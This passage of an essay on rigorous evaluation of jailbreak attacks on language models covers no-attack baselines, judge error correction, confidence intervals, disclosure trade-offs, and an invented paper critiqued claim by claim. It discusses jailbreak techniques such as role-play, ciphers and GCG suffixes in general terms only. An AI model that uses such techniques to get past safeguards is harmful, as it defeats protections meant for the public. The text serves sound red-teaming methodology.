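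The evidence needed to show that a defense fails depends on what its makers claimed. One confirmed harmful answer disproves a claim that the defense stops every attack, but testing a claim that it stops 90% of attacks requires a success rate. Authors also need to test every defense they say they have beaten. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) reviews papers on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a computer by measuring things like its timing. It counts testing only some of those defenses as a flaw, and reports the flaw in one of the 15 papers to which this criterion applied.

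The hardest claim to support is that an attack enables real harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "human uplift study" for research that measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with existing tools such as web search. Many of these studies assign people to groups at random. Besides groups using the jailbroken model and existing tools, a jailbreak study would need a third group using the same model with its safeguards working, because the model may help people even when it refuses the worst requests. Researchers could use harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for harmful ones.

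### Controls for a success rate

The most useful control is to send the same requests without the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the same settings and number of tries, which can make a large difference. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 fifty times, on a setting that makes its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best one scored 88% on that model and many scored below 60%. Repeating the plain requests therefore did about as well as the best jailbreak, although the two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

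Comparing attacks with plain requests can also show when an attack backfires. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those models may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have made mistakes.

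A paper should also compare the attacked model's answers with those of a weaker model that anyone can use. If the weaker model's answers are equally useful, the attack works but adds little to what misusers already have. Anthropic made this argument in its defense in the Fable 5 dispute. Authors should give the weaker model the same number of tries and no extra hints. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask that reports compare the model with human experts or novices, or explain what they used instead.

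People also have to check the judge. Gao recommends reporting two figures from a sample of responses that people have labeled. One is the judge's precision, which is the share of its apparent successes that are real, and the other is its sensitivity, the share of real successes it catches. Together they give a corrected rate:

true rate = measured rate × precision / sensitivity

If the measured rate is 60%, the precision 80% and the sensitivity 96%, the true rate is 50%. Authors can't reuse another paper's precision, because it depends on how often the attack works as well as on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges tested on one model's answers did worse on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are still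 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. If people confirm 90 of 100 apparent successes, the 95% interval for the judge's precision is 83% to 94%, which is good enough for most purposes. If the 100 checks are spread over four models and people confirm 23 of 25 for one model, its interval is 75% to 98%. Some attacks use a judge to choose among candidate prompts, which can favor prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using a different judge for the final score where possible.

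Evertz and colleagues advise authors to report the exact model version and how and when they accessed it, since versions with the same name can behave very differently.

The record should include every attempt. Nguyen and colleagues want authors to keep each prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries and the rule for when to stop. Otherwise a team could try an attack for a week and report only the results from the best afternoon.

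A paper should give a confidence interval for its success rate, calculated from the number of independent requests rather than the number of responses. Suppose researchers try an attack 20 times on each of 50 requests, and half of the 1,000 responses are successes. Treating the responses as independent gives a 95% interval of 47% to 53%. But if the attack always works on 25 of the requests and never on the others, the evidence amounts to 25 successes out of 50, and the interval is about 36% to 64%.

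### Where the recommendations disagree

The published recommendations agree on most of these controls but not on what to make public. Nguyen and colleagues want authors to release the text of every request and state the version of the attack code. Beyer and colleagues want authors to use complete public test sets and publish either the judge's code or a detailed description of it. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts, code and attack names, partly so that developers can't train on them.

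Each approach suits its purpose. Researchers comparing two attacks need a shared set of requests, and it does little harm if the set is old and well known. But a benchmark that ranks products becomes useless once developers have trained on it.

STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports on a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Authors can leave out sensitive details, including ways of getting around safeguards, if they show those details to an independent body such as a government AI institute. This compromise also suits attack papers. For these, the body should state publicly whether it ran the attack or only read about it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for developers who report on their own models, and they warn that it isn't sufficient for studies that attack a model or measure uplift.

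Researchers also disagree about which number to report. Beyer and colleagues want papers to separate attacks that get one try from those that get many, and to compare attacks with equal budgets. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting how success grows with the number of tries. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be most informative, since a single dangerous answer can matter more than a typical one.

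In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack on an open-weight model with 36 combinations of the attack's settings. The best combination worked on 81% of requests and the average across combinations was 16%, but every request succeeded with at least one combination. They want papers to report all three figures.

The curve is probably the most useful of these, because a developer can compare it with the number of tries a real attacker would get before someone noticed. An average over settings is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding ten useless ones would lower the average without making the attack less dangerous. Each request had 36 chances to succeed in the combined figure of 100%, so that figure should be compared with the result of trying the plain request 36 times.

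### Is another attack on a known weakness worth publishing?

A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts argues that researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores. Researchers already know that role-play and ciphers can defeat safeguards, and that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. They therefore learn very little from a new fictional scenario that works 5% more often, or from a small change that gets an old attack past a patch.

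According to the post, papers are still welcome if they break a defense with a strong claim to robustness, find a new kind of weakness, or test a new kind of system, such as AI agents. The post argues that small improvements don't matter much, citing the fact that researchers still test models with GCG, an early attack that adds a computer-generated string to a request, rather than with its slightly better successors.

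The author also records some objections. One is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help judge it. Another is that minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to something bigger. The author largely agrees with both but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems. A third objection is that models are getting harder to break. The author attributes most of this to the extra layers around closed models and thinks a determined attacker could still get through.

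Defenses keep changing, which is a good reason to repeat old attacks but not necessarily to publish new ones. A model that resisted role-play last year may fail after an update. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, uses only known attacks. It applies the same requests and scoring rules with and without the attack, so that later versions can track whether models improve.

Old attacks can still make a defense look better than it is. Beyer and colleagues describe a model trained to resist GCG. It also held up fairly well against another attack that aims for the same opening words in the answer, but remained vulnerable to one that uses a second model to rewrite the request. Testers therefore need some new variants, which they can add to a private test without writing a paper about each one. Authors who do write a paper can publish the measurements and send the prompts only to developers and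 testers. Publishing the prompt as well is hardest to justify for a minor variant, because researchers learn little from it and people who want to misuse it can still paste it in.

### An invented paper, claim by claim

Suppose a paper announces a universal jailbreak that works on 90% of harmful requests, transfers to other models, defeats existing defenses and enables novices to make weapons. The authors tested it on a closed model, Model A, using 50 requests they hadn't used to develop the attack, 30 about hacking and 20 about chemical weapons. They tried the attack up to 20 times on each request, and an automated judge counted 45 of the 50 requests as successes. They also sent each request once without the attack, and two succeeded.

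Reviewers ask for expert checks of the judge and 20 tries for each plain request. The experts confirm 36 of the 45 successes and find no missed successes in a sample of the other responses. They also confirm that 12 of the plain requests succeed within 20 tries.

The first claim, that Model A has a weakness, is secure. One confirmed answer would have been enough.

The success rate falls from 90% to 72% (36 of 50), with a 95% interval of 58% to 83%. The right baseline is the 24% success rate for the plain requests, not the original 4%. The attack succeeded on 25 requests where the plain version failed, and failed on only one where the plain version succeeded. If the attack made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million times. The attack clearly helps, but the figure in the abstract is too high.

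The results by subject weaken the claim that the attack is "universal." It worked on 27 of the 30 hacking requests (90%) but only 9 of the 20 chemical weapons requests (45%). By FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, it is probably universal for hacking, though the interval (74% to 97%) extends slightly below the threshold. It isn't universal for chemical weapons, because the whole interval (26% to 66%) is below the threshold.

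The authors tested whether the attack transferred to two more models, and the experts checked those answers too. On Model B, which is open-weight, the attack succeeded on 30 requests and 20 plain tries at each request succeeded on 26, so the model was already easy to misuse. On Model C, the attack succeeded on four requests and the plain tries succeeded on one. Three extra successes could easily be luck. The authors should say that they found little evidence of transfer.

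The paper names three defenses but gives test results for only one, a filter placed around Model B. With the filter on, the attack succeeded on 18 requests instead of 30, so the filter made the attack less effective but didn't stop it.

To assess the claim about novices, two chemists compared the nine successful chemical answers with those of a weaker public model. Three of the nine contained important and correct details that the weaker model hadn't given in 20 tries. That is a reason to send the developer an urgent report, but it doesn't show that a novice could use those details, because nobody tested novices.

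Now suppose that the authors withhold the prompts. The table shows how outsiders could check the claims that remain.

| Corrected claim | How outsiders could check it without the prompts |
|---|---|
| Model A has a weakness | The developer or a government tester confirms one answer |
| The attack works on 72% of requests within 20 tries, against 24% for plain requests | Anyone with the requests can test the 24% while that version of Model A is available, but the 72% needs a blind challenge |
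| It is probably universal for hacking | A blind challenge with many more hacking requests |
| One filter lets some attacks through | The filter's makers test it with prompts they receive privately |
| Three chemical answers go beyond what a weaker public model gives | Independent chemists read the answers under secure conditions |

The extra plain tries, the expert grades and the results by subject exposed the mistakes in the abstract, which publishing the prompts alone wouldn't have corrected. The authors could publish all three without revealing the attack, but unless someone outside the team runs it, readers still have to trust that the 36 successes happened.

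### What better evidence costs

Testing an attack can take a lot of computing. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, on its default settings, runs the model 256,000 times for each request. That comes to 12.8 million runs for 50 requests, so small teams have good reason to use short test sets. But when each team picks its own requests, the next team has to rerun every older attack on its own set to make a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues suggest that new test sets include a small standard subset for teams that can't run the full set.

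Keeping good records takes much less work. McCaslin and colleagues found that authors can meet many of their 28 criteria in a few sentences. A small team can also make a smaller claim. A paper that shows one confirmed break of a supposedly robust defense can be valuable, and reviewers shouldn't demand a success rate on ten models if the authors don't claim one.

Expert grading is slow. In an illustrative example in STREAM, three experts grade each answer, and each expert takes an average of eight minutes. At that pace, grading the invented paper's 60 apparent successes on Model A and a sample of 100 other responses would take 64 hours of expert time. Few people can judge whether instructions for a chemical weapon are correct, and some of them may not want to read such material.

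Grading can also help people misuse a model. Someone who gets ten answers from it may not know which ones would work, but could find out from an expert's marks. For dangerous subjects, authors should therefore publish only the totals and store the individual marks as securely as the answers.

Even well-funded outside researchers often can't find out which safeguards a closed model was running during a test, which STREAM expects a report to state. They also can't stop the developer from changing the model before anyone repeats the test. Developers could help by keeping dated versions available to vetted testers for a year or so, with a list of the safeguards in each. This would give developers some control over who checks their products, and they might attach conditions on publishing. Researchers without special access can still record the date, save every response, and limit their claims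 to the product as it was that day.
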